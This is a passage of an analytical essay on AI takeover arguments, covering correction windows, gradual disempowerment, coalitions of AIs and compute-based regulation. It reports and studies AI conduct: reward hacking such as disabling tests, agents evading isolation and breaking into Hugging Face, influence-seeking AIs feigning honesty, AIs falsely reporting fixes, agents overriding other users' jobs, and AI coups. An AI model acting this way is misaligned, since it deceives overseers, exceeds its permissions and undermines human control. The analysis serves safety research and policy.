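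Repeated correction also takes time, so it matters that takeoff can be both continuous and fast. Suppose researchers need six months to understand a fault and develop a reliable remedy. If a new generation of AI arrives every three months, there will be two newer generations by the time they finish. If one arrives every week, there will be 26, and the AI they have learned to repair will be long obsolete. AIs that do research could speed up the repairs, but their makers would have to trust them to do the work honestly.

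Collier's original claim that even fairly fast progress gives more than one chance therefore seems too strong. It is more plausible if the small steps are spread over the company's five years than if they all happen in a month. The number of chances depends on how many steps people have time to learn from, and we can't infer that just because a graph of progress has no jumps.

Slow progress might also make people careless. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares AI with particle colliders and the first atomic bomb. Those had an obvious moment of danger, when someone would switch on the machine or set off the bomb, and scientists checked the risk beforehand. If AI improves slowly, researchers may not examine each small step carefully, since it looks so much like the one before. The post bases this guess on very few examples. But the company in our example has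 customers waiting for the next version, so it will be tempted to assume that version is safe because the last nineteen were fine.

### What has to carry over from weak AIs to strong ones

Both sides agree that researchers will learn something from weaker AIs but disagree about whether it will be enough. Collier argues that if Sable's behaviour is a stronger version of what earlier models already did, researchers should be able to use what they know about those models to contain it, and that if Sable is so different that this knowledge is useless, the book's argument depends on a discontinuity after all.

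The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the knowledge is useful but insufficient, which is how Harms describes the authors' view. A mountaineer who has trained on small hills has learned something relevant to Everest and may still die there. However, once the authors accept that earlier work is useful, their confidence has to come from a judgement about how much harder the last problem is, and people who study the same evidence can reasonably disagree about that.

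Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to think the difference could be large even if AI changes only a little. In a nuclear reactor, if every 100 neutrons produce 98 in the next generation, only about 13 will be left after 100 generations. If they produce 102, there will be more than 700, even though the individual neutrons are no different. They make the same point with Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains differ in size by a factor of only three or four. By comparison, AI models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows where any such threshold lies for AI.

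The reactor example also supports the opposite view. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor layer by layer, counted neutrons as they went and correctly predicted when the chain reaction would sustain itself. A threshold is much less dangerous if people approach it slowly and can measure how close they are. But AI researchers have no comparable way to measure an AI's aims, so a slow approach helps them less than it helped Fermi.

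A rough calculation shows how much a slow approach could help. Suppose that 24 things change between today's AIs and the first one able to take over, and that today's safety methods have a 90 per cent chance of still working after each change. If the chances are independent, the methods have about an 8 per cent chance of surviving all 24. This resembles the argument that failure is nearly certain because there are many differences between Before and After, any of which could be fatal.

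Now suppose the changes arrive two at a time over twelve releases, and developers find and repair whatever breaks before the next release. By the critical try, they have tested their methods against 22 of the changes. Only the last two are new, and the chance of surviving both is 81 per cent. Gradual progress could therefore make a large difference even though the last step remains untested.

That second figure generously assumes that every failure in a weak AI is visible and that a repair still works two releases later. It also treats all the changes as equally hard, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about the last one, when the AI gains a real chance to take over. The danger also continues after the first critical try. If the company makes ten more releases, each with two new changes and an 81 per cent chance of going well, the chance that all ten go well is only about 12 per cent. To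 avoid this, developers would need the first powerful AI with good aims to help them check its successors.

The 8 per cent figure is no more reliable. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* warns against reaching an extreme probability by multiplying many risks together as though they were independent. A method might survive the first twenty changes because it was based on a correct understanding of how AIs form aims, in which case it would probably survive the rest too. If the 24 risks were perfectly correlated, the methods would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all of them. The critical-try argument doesn't establish whether the right figure is nearer to 8 or 90 per cent.

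How people fill this gap depends largely on what they think training does to an AI. Barnett accepts that GPT-4's apparently ethical behaviour could be a pretence, but he thinks the simpler explanation is that good behaviour generalises well, as these models' other abilities do. He adds that this does not prove that smarter AIs will be easy to align. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that an AI trained to predict birds does not become a bird. They think that whatever makes a model seem friendly in training probably does not make it deeply friendly, and that the difference will show once it can invent technology and create new options for itself.

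### Faults that developers have already found

Developers have already corrected many faults in their AIs. Microsoft dealt with Sydney, and developers reversed later embarrassments such as the 2025 episode in which the Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Collier could think of few faults that had been too technically difficult to fix. She blamed some of the others on developers' conflicting incentives. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users keeps them coming back. She thought developers could fix the rest with a little work, using existing methods. This is only partly reassuring, because she also thought that people might solve the technical problems and still fail through laziness or the pursuit of power.

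Other faults lasted longer. In late 2022, companies trained their models in English to refuse requests for drug recipes. One commenter quotes a passage of the book which says that users in 2024 could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. The training had not fully carried over to the same question in another language.

*Reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, is a closer parallel to the problem with Sable. For instance, a model might switch off the tests that check a program instead of making the program work. A participant in the discussion of Harms's essay noted that reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and two of Anthropic's 2025 models was bad enough to annoy paying customers. The companies knew about the problem before release but could not solve it in time. It had eased by the autumn of 2025, and the participant expected further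 improvement, but thought it might be extremely hard to remove every such fault before a release.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* criticizes the book for dwelling on accidents with reactors and spacecraft and never mentioning the ones that worked. The criticism is fair if the question is whether engineers can learn from experience. But almost all of those successes came after earlier failures that engineers had survived, so they provide little evidence about a failure that leaves nobody to learn from it.

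In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

Someone who believes in gradual correction can say they predicted this kind of failure, in which capable AIs did something seriously wrong, outsiders found out how it happened, and humans kept control of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that developers had known about reward hacking for well over a year, yet it came back in a form that defeated their attempts to keep the agents apart. They could add that agents chasing a score reveal little about an AI that wants power and is patient enough to wait for it.

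Both readings seem right but incomplete. The break-in counts against the suggestion in *Will there be warning shots?* that AIs might do nothing unambiguously alarming while they are too weak to be dangerous. It also counts against the hope that a fault developers notice in weak models will stay fixed in stronger ones. It does not show whether people will respond. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that each new escape attempt will seem like old news because it is only a little more competent than the last.

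*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* also questions whether warnings are useful to people who do not know what to do about them. It gives the example of OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible. Experts warned the company about the design for years before the vessel imploded in 2023 with five people aboard. OceanGate could at least have stopped diving. An AI company could also stop, but if it has close rivals, it may expect them to continue.

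### How certain the outcome is

Collier's criticism does not refute the claim that AI could be dangerous without a fast takeoff, which she accepts. Even if AI improves smoothly, developers may reach a point at which a mistake is irreversible, and by then they will have tested their methods only on AIs that could not take over. That is enough to reject the idea that slow progress makes people safe.

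The claim that doom is nearly certain without a fast takeoff fails. In his reply to Collier, Harms conceded that the book does not show that people would certainly die if someone built superintelligence, and said he would be skeptical of any reader who became that confident because of it. He also rejected the defense that the book means only that today's methods would fail. The outcome depends on how good the methods are when someone first builds a superintelligence, and he thought that much harder to predict than what a superintelligence with the wrong aims would do.

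Other reviewers reached similar conclusions for different reasons. According to Lawfare's review, the book cannot conclusively settle what will happen before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, or whether a misaligned AI would win. Mowshowitz, who admires the book, also thinks its authors are overconfident, but argues that a large chance of losing to such an AI is reason enough not to build it.

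The difference between a large risk and near-certainty still affects what people should do. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that neither the book's argument nor his objection to it was about a 10 per cent chance of ruin. If failure is nearly certain, safety research at the leading companies is almost useless, and drastic measures such as the book's proposal to limit who can own AI chips look like the only hope. If the chance of failure is 10 or even 50 per cent, work that reduces it by a few percentage points could be among the most valuable things anyone does.

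The company in our example has a better chance of correcting its AI than the nine people do, because it sees many weaker versions and has time to study them. But it may have fewer practice releases than it expects. Its AI starts with machines, money and customers, so it needs less ability to take over, and the first release able to do so might be the eighth rather than the twentieth. An AI that can take over with only slightly more than human ability will at least resemble the systems its makers have already tested. The nine people won't have that advantage, because their AI has to out-invent the whole world from a single room, and they may never have seen a weaker version of it for longer than a day.

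## Loss of human control when no project leads

Suppose six large companies sell AI of about the same quality for ten years. They copy one another's ideas, and none is ever more than a few months ahead. Premise 3 is then false, because no project does most of the improving, and no company's AI could defeat all the others. People might still lose control. They might hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take those decisions back, or AIs from several companies might turn against people together.

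### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano (2019) described a world like this in *What failure looks like*. He thought a catastrophe would probably not come from one powerful AI that takes its makers by surprise, and he told a different story in two parts.

Christiano's story starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. An AI that has to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Training an AI to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because nobody can easily check whether it has succeeded. Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not.

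For example, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints. At first the AI might do this by helping officers solve crimes, but eventually it may be easier to hide failures and pressure people who complain. The force can switch to a better measure when somebody notices, and Christiano expected such repairs to work for a while. But they make the system more complicated, until only another AI, trained on another measure, can make the next repair. Meanwhile people are getting richer, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

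In the second part, training also produces some AIs that seek influence for its own sake. These would score well, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such AIs, but he thought they would be hard to remove. If developers trust the AIs that seem honest, influence-seekers have a reason to seem honest. Once people can no longer follow what the AIs are doing, the inspectors have to be AIs too, and some of those may also seek influence.

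In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking AI systems behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts the systems they run. A few stop following instructions, which makes the disruption worse and causes others to fail or defect. Christiano called this a *correlated automation failure* and expected it to happen during a crisis, when society is least able to recover. If people had handled every small failure well until then, they might never have had a medium-sized one to warn them.

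Humans could also lose control without visible destruction. A general might give an order and find that the automated army ignores it. In the comments on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers had taken the story to mean a takeover without robot armies. He pointed out that by then every effective army would be robotic, so humanity could not retake the weapons by force. In this story, governments have already bought the weapons, so no AI needs to build any in secret.

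### Institutions that no longer need people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI plans to take it. Governments and companies have usually had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do all the work, governments and companies will no longer have that reason.

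In the economy, a company whose managers take a week to approve a decision loses business to one whose AI decides in a minute. People lose their wages first, and later their say in what companies produce. In culture, AIs produce most of what people read and watch. Until now, a set of beliefs that left its followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them, but AIs could keep spreading such beliefs. The state can fund itself by taxing AI companies and use AI to write and enforce its laws, so strikes threaten it much less.

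Each of these changes makes the others easier. People without wages have less power to demand protective laws, and people who have grown up on AI-made entertainment may see nothing wrong with an AI-run ministry. Humans can lose control this way without anyone wanting it, if each company and government follows the incentives its competitors create.

This argument requires AIs that are cheaper than people at nearly everything and that people use nearly everywhere. Unlike premise 4, it does not require an AI that is better than humans at war or persuasion. The nine people's AI could not cause this kind of loss of control from one room, however clever it was, because that would take an industry with enough data centres to replace most of the workforce.

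### A point of no return that nobody notices

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AI.

The invented figures below describe a country that gradually gives AI its essential work, such as running the power grid, distributing food and processing payments. Both columns are shares of all essential work.

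| Year | Work that AI does | AI's work that people could take back within a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 per cent | all of it, with capacity for 30 per cent |
| 2 | 10 per cent | all of it, with capacity for 25 per cent |
| 3 | 20 per cent | all of it, with nothing to spare |
| 4 | 40 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 5 | 80 per cent | 10 per cent |

People can take back less control from AI each year because experienced staff retire and companies remove the manual controls. Christiano adds in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people now often have to understand an AI system well to install it, but that AI may take over installation too.

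After the end of year 3, the government can no longer switch off every AI in the country and still keep essential services running. Nothing alarming happens in year 3. Electricity is cheap, deliveries arrive on time, and the AIs do as they are told. If one of the six companies became worried and withdrew its product, its customers would switch to another company's.

In year 5, ministers discover that the AIs running the grid have been giving data centres priority over homes. They order a change and the AIs report making it, but the blackouts continue. Switching off all the AIs would leave the country with only 30 per cent of its essential services, so the ministers decide to live with the blackouts. They had already lost the ability to regain control in year 3, when they had no reason to check whether they still had it.

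The exact date depends on what people are willing to endure. A government prepared to lose a quarter of its essential services for a time could still act in year 4. It could also reduce its dependence by retraining staff over several years, as long as the AIs did not obstruct it. So dependence by itself is not a takeover. A country that depends on well-behaved AIs may be comfortable, but it can no longer correct them if it has misjudged them.

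### Seizure by many AIs together

Several AIs might also seize power deliberately. In the comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo said he understood Christiano's correlated automation failure this way. He imagined powerful AIs deciding it was time to defect and forming a coalition to overthrow the old order, much as human plotters do in a coup.

A coup of this kind doesn't need a leading project, since the AIs only have to be strong enough together. Unlike gradual disempowerment, though, it requires them to share aims or strike a bargain. They might share aims because they are copies of one model that a developer has sold to thousands of customers. AIs with different aims would have to agree on how to divide the world afterwards and trust one another to keep the agreement. Any of them could instead warn the humans, perhaps in return for a reward.

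Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's post, suggested that AIs might find such bargains easier than people do, because they could merge their goals or become copies of one another. He imagined countries under competitive pressure letting their AI-run companies merge until one AI controlled a whole economy and could then dominate humanity. So a world that began with no leading project could still end up with a single dominant AI.

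The risk depends heavily on how alike the AIs are. Suppose a coup needs ten AIs and each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to join. The chance that all ten join is one in ten billion if they decide independently, but one in ten if they are copies that always decide alike. Six companies with very different AIs would be much safer in this respect than six that trained their models on the same data and copied one another's methods.

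Even AIs that never communicate can act alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a routing experiment in which AI agents given the same traffic warning reacted in the same way, which left the whole group worse off. In mixed groups with a high share of agents, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and people's averaged 44.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar problem in groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. When all nine saw the same information, groups using the model Sol completed 6 jobs on average and groups using Gemini about 5. Giving each agent a different number raised both averages to 7.25. Giving all nine the same number did not help the Sol groups and made little difference to the Gemini groups, which suggests that the agents needed a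 way to act differently from one another. Agents using a third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever numbers they received.

A traffic jam is very different from a coup, but these results make it more plausible that thousands of AIs could respond to a crisis in the same harmful way without planning to.

### When agents work in groups

Other experiments concern groups in which no agent seeks power but the group does worse than one of its members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine that used the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

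In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models, but only 5 and 1 with the remaining two.

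More capable models were not consistently worse. When recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix problems they found outside their own part of the job. These differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, though the link was much weaker in the news task. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with power to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

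In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people, which is closer to the situation of six rival companies. Across 77 scenarios in which users shared a scarce resource, they compared one agent serving everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one set, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent.

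Part of the trouble was that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, four to seven times per run. In simulated group bookings, a user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid without having read it.

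Simple changes sometimes removed the problem. In a simulated clinic, firmer instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 70 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a single agent without the firmer instructions.

These results support one of Kulveit and colleagues' claims, that well-behaved AIs don't necessarily add up to a well-behaved system. They provide little evidence about whether whole societies would lose control, because the largest teams had 52 agents, the tasks were short, and there were no citizens, courts or newspapers to react when something went wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues also chose tasks in which earlier work had found teams behaving worse than single agents.

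The remedies may be harder to apply outside the laboratory. Several of them gave one agent authority over the rest, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared systems that arise on their own may have no one with that authority. A government could take the role among six rival companies, but if it gave the job to a single AI, it would concentrate power in a way that the six-company world seemed to avoid.

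Agents that cannot share a computing budget also look unlikely to organise a coup. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had a common goal and communicated well enough to pursue it together.

### Whether people could stop it

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people who dislike a technology also form movements, change the law or refuse to use it. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself provoke major social upheaval before the AI arrives. Tom Davidson argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that a slow-growing problem is easier to understand as it develops, and that the more people it harms, the more have a reason to solve it.

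In the imagined country, however, people have little to protest about until year 4 or 5, and by then a strike achieves nothing because AI does most of the work. Christiano expected popular demands for reform, but thought they would mostly be misguided. Jedlička's criticism is a reason to think a quiet slide into powerlessness is less likely, but it doesn't show that the outcome would be safe. Public resistance could save the country in year 2, but by year 5 it could itself set off a correlated failure.

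Another hope is that competing AIs would keep one another in check. A company would profit from exposing a rival's misbehaving product and could use its own AI to investigate. This protects people if at least some of the AIs aim to keep humans in control. If all of them have slightly wrong aims, they may guard against one another's gains without protecting human interests. AIs that share a weakness may also fail to notice it in each other.

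Davidson objects mainly because he expects people with capital to stay influential. He argues that people will lose their wages, but some will still own companies, land and data centres, and AI can invest on their behalf. If AIs own nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if AIs do earn wages, governments can tax those wages heavily.

One reply is that owning something is different from controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend it. Property also depends on a state that enforces it, so owners would be relying on the institution that Kulveit and colleagues expect to stop serving people. But the royal example also counts against the reply, because English kings noticed they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded.

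Davidson thinks it much more likely that a few people end up with nearly all the power than that everyone loses it. Perhaps dozens of people run the leading companies and governments. If their AIs are honest, the AIs will tell them that they are about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a way to prevent it. He guesses that a world where humans solve the technical problem of alignment but all lose power anyway is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

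He found the opposing case more convincing when he imagined about twenty leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs. An agreement among three companies involves three pairs of relationships, while one among twenty involves 190. If leading AI projects are so expensive that only three companies can afford them, their owners could coordinate to keep control, though they would hold a frightening amount of power themselves. If many companies can afford such projects, no single AI can easily dominate, but competition is much harder to restrain.

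Davidson also doubts that AI would stay at the level of misalignment the gradual story needs, where AIs are aligned enough not to seize power but still misaligned enough that people lose it. Companies would have millions of AIs working on alignment for years, and he expects those AIs either to solve the problem or to sabotage the work. Sabotage would bring back the familiar danger of AIs that seek power. This seems to be the best reason to think gradual disempowerment is the less likely route to losing control. The argument is weaker if customers prefer a slightly misaligned product, since nobody would then have much reason to ask for a fix.

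### Whether any of this is rapid

Gradual disempowerment takes years, even when the technology is ready, because companies and governments must first install AI almost everywhere. It is therefore slower than the takeover in the original argument. Christiano wrote that he was frightened even if people had several years. He added that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations would look more like the familiar picture of a sudden takeover, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory.

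The last stage could still take only days, whether a correlated failure spread through a country's power, payment and transport systems or many AIs staged a coup. In the imagined country, though, that speed would matter little, because the government had lost its means of recovery two years earlier.

The coup scenario drops the single project in premise 3 but keeps most of the original argument, because the AIs must still be able to win, have harmful aims and escape detection. Gradual disempowerment is a different argument. It doesn't require an AI that improves itself or holds a decisive lead, and the AIs' aims can be only slightly wrong. If it is convincing, it is a reason to worry about a five-year takeoff with many companies, but not a new reason to expect an AI built by nine people to take over the world in a week.

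## How project size affects warning, safety work and regulation

The company's project in our example would be hard to hide. Its data centres use as much electricity as power plants produce, only a few manufacturers can make its chips, and its investors want to know where their money goes. The nine people need one room and about as much electricity as a few kitchen ovens. A government that wanted to inspect both projects would know where to find the company, but might never learn that the smaller project existed.

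### What outsiders can see and do

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes monitoring computing power as one of the most promising ways to check on AI developers, partly because leading systems need so much of it. Governments could control where chips go, or require manufacturers to modify them so outsiders can verify how they are used. Tracking chips from the factory would probably work better than searching for secret data centres, because a developer can train one model across several buildings.

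A large project also has thousands of employees who may object to what it is doing, while a group of nine people who chose one another is less likely to include a dissenter. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition calling for governments to be able to slow AI development.

Money helps with safety work too. A company with 3,000 staff can put 100 of them on safety and still have almost 97 per cent for everything else. If the nine-person project puts one person on safety full-time, it has a ninth fewer people for everything else.

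Courts can fine a company or order it to withdraw a product, while a team of nine may have too little money to pay for any serious harm it causes. But the threat of a lawsuit only helps prevent accidents that leave the courts working. It gives neither project much extra reason to avoid a takeover, because nobody could sue afterwards.

Rivalry makes a large project less willing to use these advantages. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said that the pause had "a real competitive cost". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. So companies with close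 rivals do sometimes pause, but a six-year pause would be much harder for them to accept than a six-week one.

Governments may not want AI companies to pause development for long. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government that regulates the company may therefore also be counting on it to stay ahead of a foreign competitor.

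### Research that stays inside the company

An inspector can see a data centre from the road but may not know whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running a million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before outsiders noticed. Existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover this use or do not specify which figures companies must report.

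In 2025, researchers who spoke to the news site Transformer thought companies' best private models were only about one release ahead of the public ones. Investors rewarded a visible lead, so hiding a better model was expensive. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* also quotes Davidson warning that this could change once internal AI does most of the research. A company might then gain more by using its best model to build the next one than by selling it.

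Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and how they divide their research budget between people, experiments and AI workers. Those figures would help economists estimate *r*, which they now have to infer from published papers and news reports. Companies would also report incidents and how they decide to give an AI more internal work.

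Reports may not be enough if a company misunderstands its own AI. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that independent evaluators could test systems before a company uses them internally, or work permanently inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. Sarma and colleagues agree that companies are best placed to track automation, and think that guesses from outside would be far less reliable. But no company wants to be the only one to publish figures that rivals and regulators could use against it. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that companies agree on common standards or that governments organise the sharing.

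The reports would also have to be frequent. If AI progress became ten times as fast as it is today, a quarterly report would cover as much progress as now takes two and a half years. The systems it described might be obsolete before officials could read it and meet to discuss it.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which slows this process. The wait makes a three-month generation about 15 per cent longer and doubles the length of a two-week one. A fixed delay therefore has more effect when improvement is fast, which is when people most need the time. But 14 days is still very short for finding a hidden fault in an AI's aims.

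None of this applies to the nine people, because they use their AI internally from the first day and no regulator knows to ask them for a report. Even if officials knew about them, rules that apply only to frontier projects would not cover them, because their AI might look unimpressive until shortly before it became dangerous.

### Compute thresholds

Many rules classify AI models by the number of calculations used to train them, so that regulators don't have to judge what each model can do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and applies its strictest duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

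Unlike a test of ability, a threshold on training compute lets a regulator step in before the model exists, because the developer can estimate in advance how many operations the training run will take. But the threshold only works if dangerous systems need a lot of compute, and the amount they need keeps falling.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer would need about 1/216 of the compute to train a model of the same ability after three years. The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. It uses the 2025 price of $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations and assumes eight H100s, a common AI chip, each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

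| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost at 2025 prices | Time on eight H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $67 million | 1,000 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $11 million | 165 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $1.9 million | 28 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $310,000 | 4.6 years |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | $51,000 | 9 months |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | $8,600 | 7 weeks |

In the first year, only a well-funded project could train the model, and the law would apply to it. By the fourth year, the nine people could pay for the training with their own savings, and the training run would be less than a thousandth of California's threshold.

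California's compute threshold for frontier models may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so they are not frontier models under the state's definition. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan was describing only most of the year's models.

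If regulators lowered the threshold sixfold every year, they would soon be supervising thousands of university groups and small firms, nearly all of them harmless.

The table may make thresholds look less useful than they are, for two reasons. First, as Epoch AI suggested, much of the gain may be confined to very large training runs, so a small project would get less of it. Second, if everyone uses the same methods, the nine people can train this model in year 4 only because a company trained a similar one years earlier. By year 4, people may have learned how such a model fails and strengthened whatever it could attack. A threshold that delays small projects by three or four years therefore helps if people use that time to prepare, unless a small project finds a method that the large ones don't have.

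### Eight chips or one gaming card

According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book proposes a much lower limit: nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Harms notes that eight such chips cost over $200,000, so the limit would affect few private citizens. For comparison, the largest training runs in 2025 used tens of thousands of chips.

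Under the table's assumptions, a team within the limit would need about 1,000 years to train today's 10²⁶-operation model, so the limit would hold back ordinary methods for several years. But it would not stop the project Byrnes describes, which might need only one gaming card and would take about ten weeks on eight H100s.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for one AI chip, because of slow communication and limited memory. This is a good reason to doubt that a team could get around the limit with many cheap chips if its method needs them to work closely together, but it doesn't apply to a method that runs on a single card.

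Yudkowsky and Soares also want to halt research that could lead to superintelligence, which matters more for a small project. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, have drafted an international agreement along these lines. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training, but people could keep using today's AI. The ban could prevent someone from finding or publishing a method that needs few chips, but inspectors would find it harder to detect a small group's research than to count chips.

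### Plan A and the chips nobody finds

In 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, the most detailed recent plan for slowing AI. The scenario it describes, called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

The two countries would first find nearly all the world's AI chips. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are the size of small cities, and manufacturers' customer records would lead to the rest. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The countries would then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could inspect the other's work. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10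 billion, and that monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

That leaves 1.5 per cent of the chips. If one secret project had all of them, with λ at 0.6 and equally good software, it would progress about 12 times slower than an unrestricted project with the other 98.5 per cent. But the plan restricts the legal projects. If an agreement took effect in 2029 and stretched the last year of progress over eleven years, the legal projects would progress about 11 times slower than they could, so the secret project would nearly keep up with them. If λ were 0.3, the secret project would be about three times as fast as the legal ones.

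Rodriguez and Cox report the planners' view that a secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind. This view becomes more plausible over time, because factories keep making new chips that inspectors can track from the start, so the missing chips become a smaller share of the total. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of the planners had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain very uncertain.

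A more efficient algorithm would make the missing chips far more dangerous. If Byrnes is right that the world's chips will be able to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, 1.5 per cent of those chips could run a few million.

In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter called this the plan's main weakness, since researchers might publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the spread of such ideas, as they do with nuclear weapons research. Another commenter thought that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and a participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argued that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute than leading systems are rare. Their rarity is less reassuring over a ten-year delay, because a single such breakthrough would make the plan fail.

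Plan A includes measures to slow work on algorithms. It needs them because if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a ten-year delay would cut the compute needed by a factor of 60 million. Progress would be much slower than that with the leading companies under restraint. But as another commenter noticed, the plan lets the number of chips grow while it holds algorithms back, so any breakthrough would have more hardware available to run on. One alternative is to restrict the supply of chips instead and let algorithms improve slowly.

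Kokotajlo saw some benefit in restricting what researchers may tell one another, but worried that this would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Governments would also still pose a danger under such secrecy. If American and Chinese officials both knew of a very efficient algorithm, either government could run it in secret, and neither could be sure that the other had not done so.

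Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even perfect inspection would not settle what each country gets from an agreement. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which the US government might refuse. The Chinese government might see an agreement that preserved America's lead as an attempt to contain China. Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario should have included serious domestic regulation before the agreement, because a country that already restrains its own companies is more likely to reach one.

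### Access before release and limits on ability

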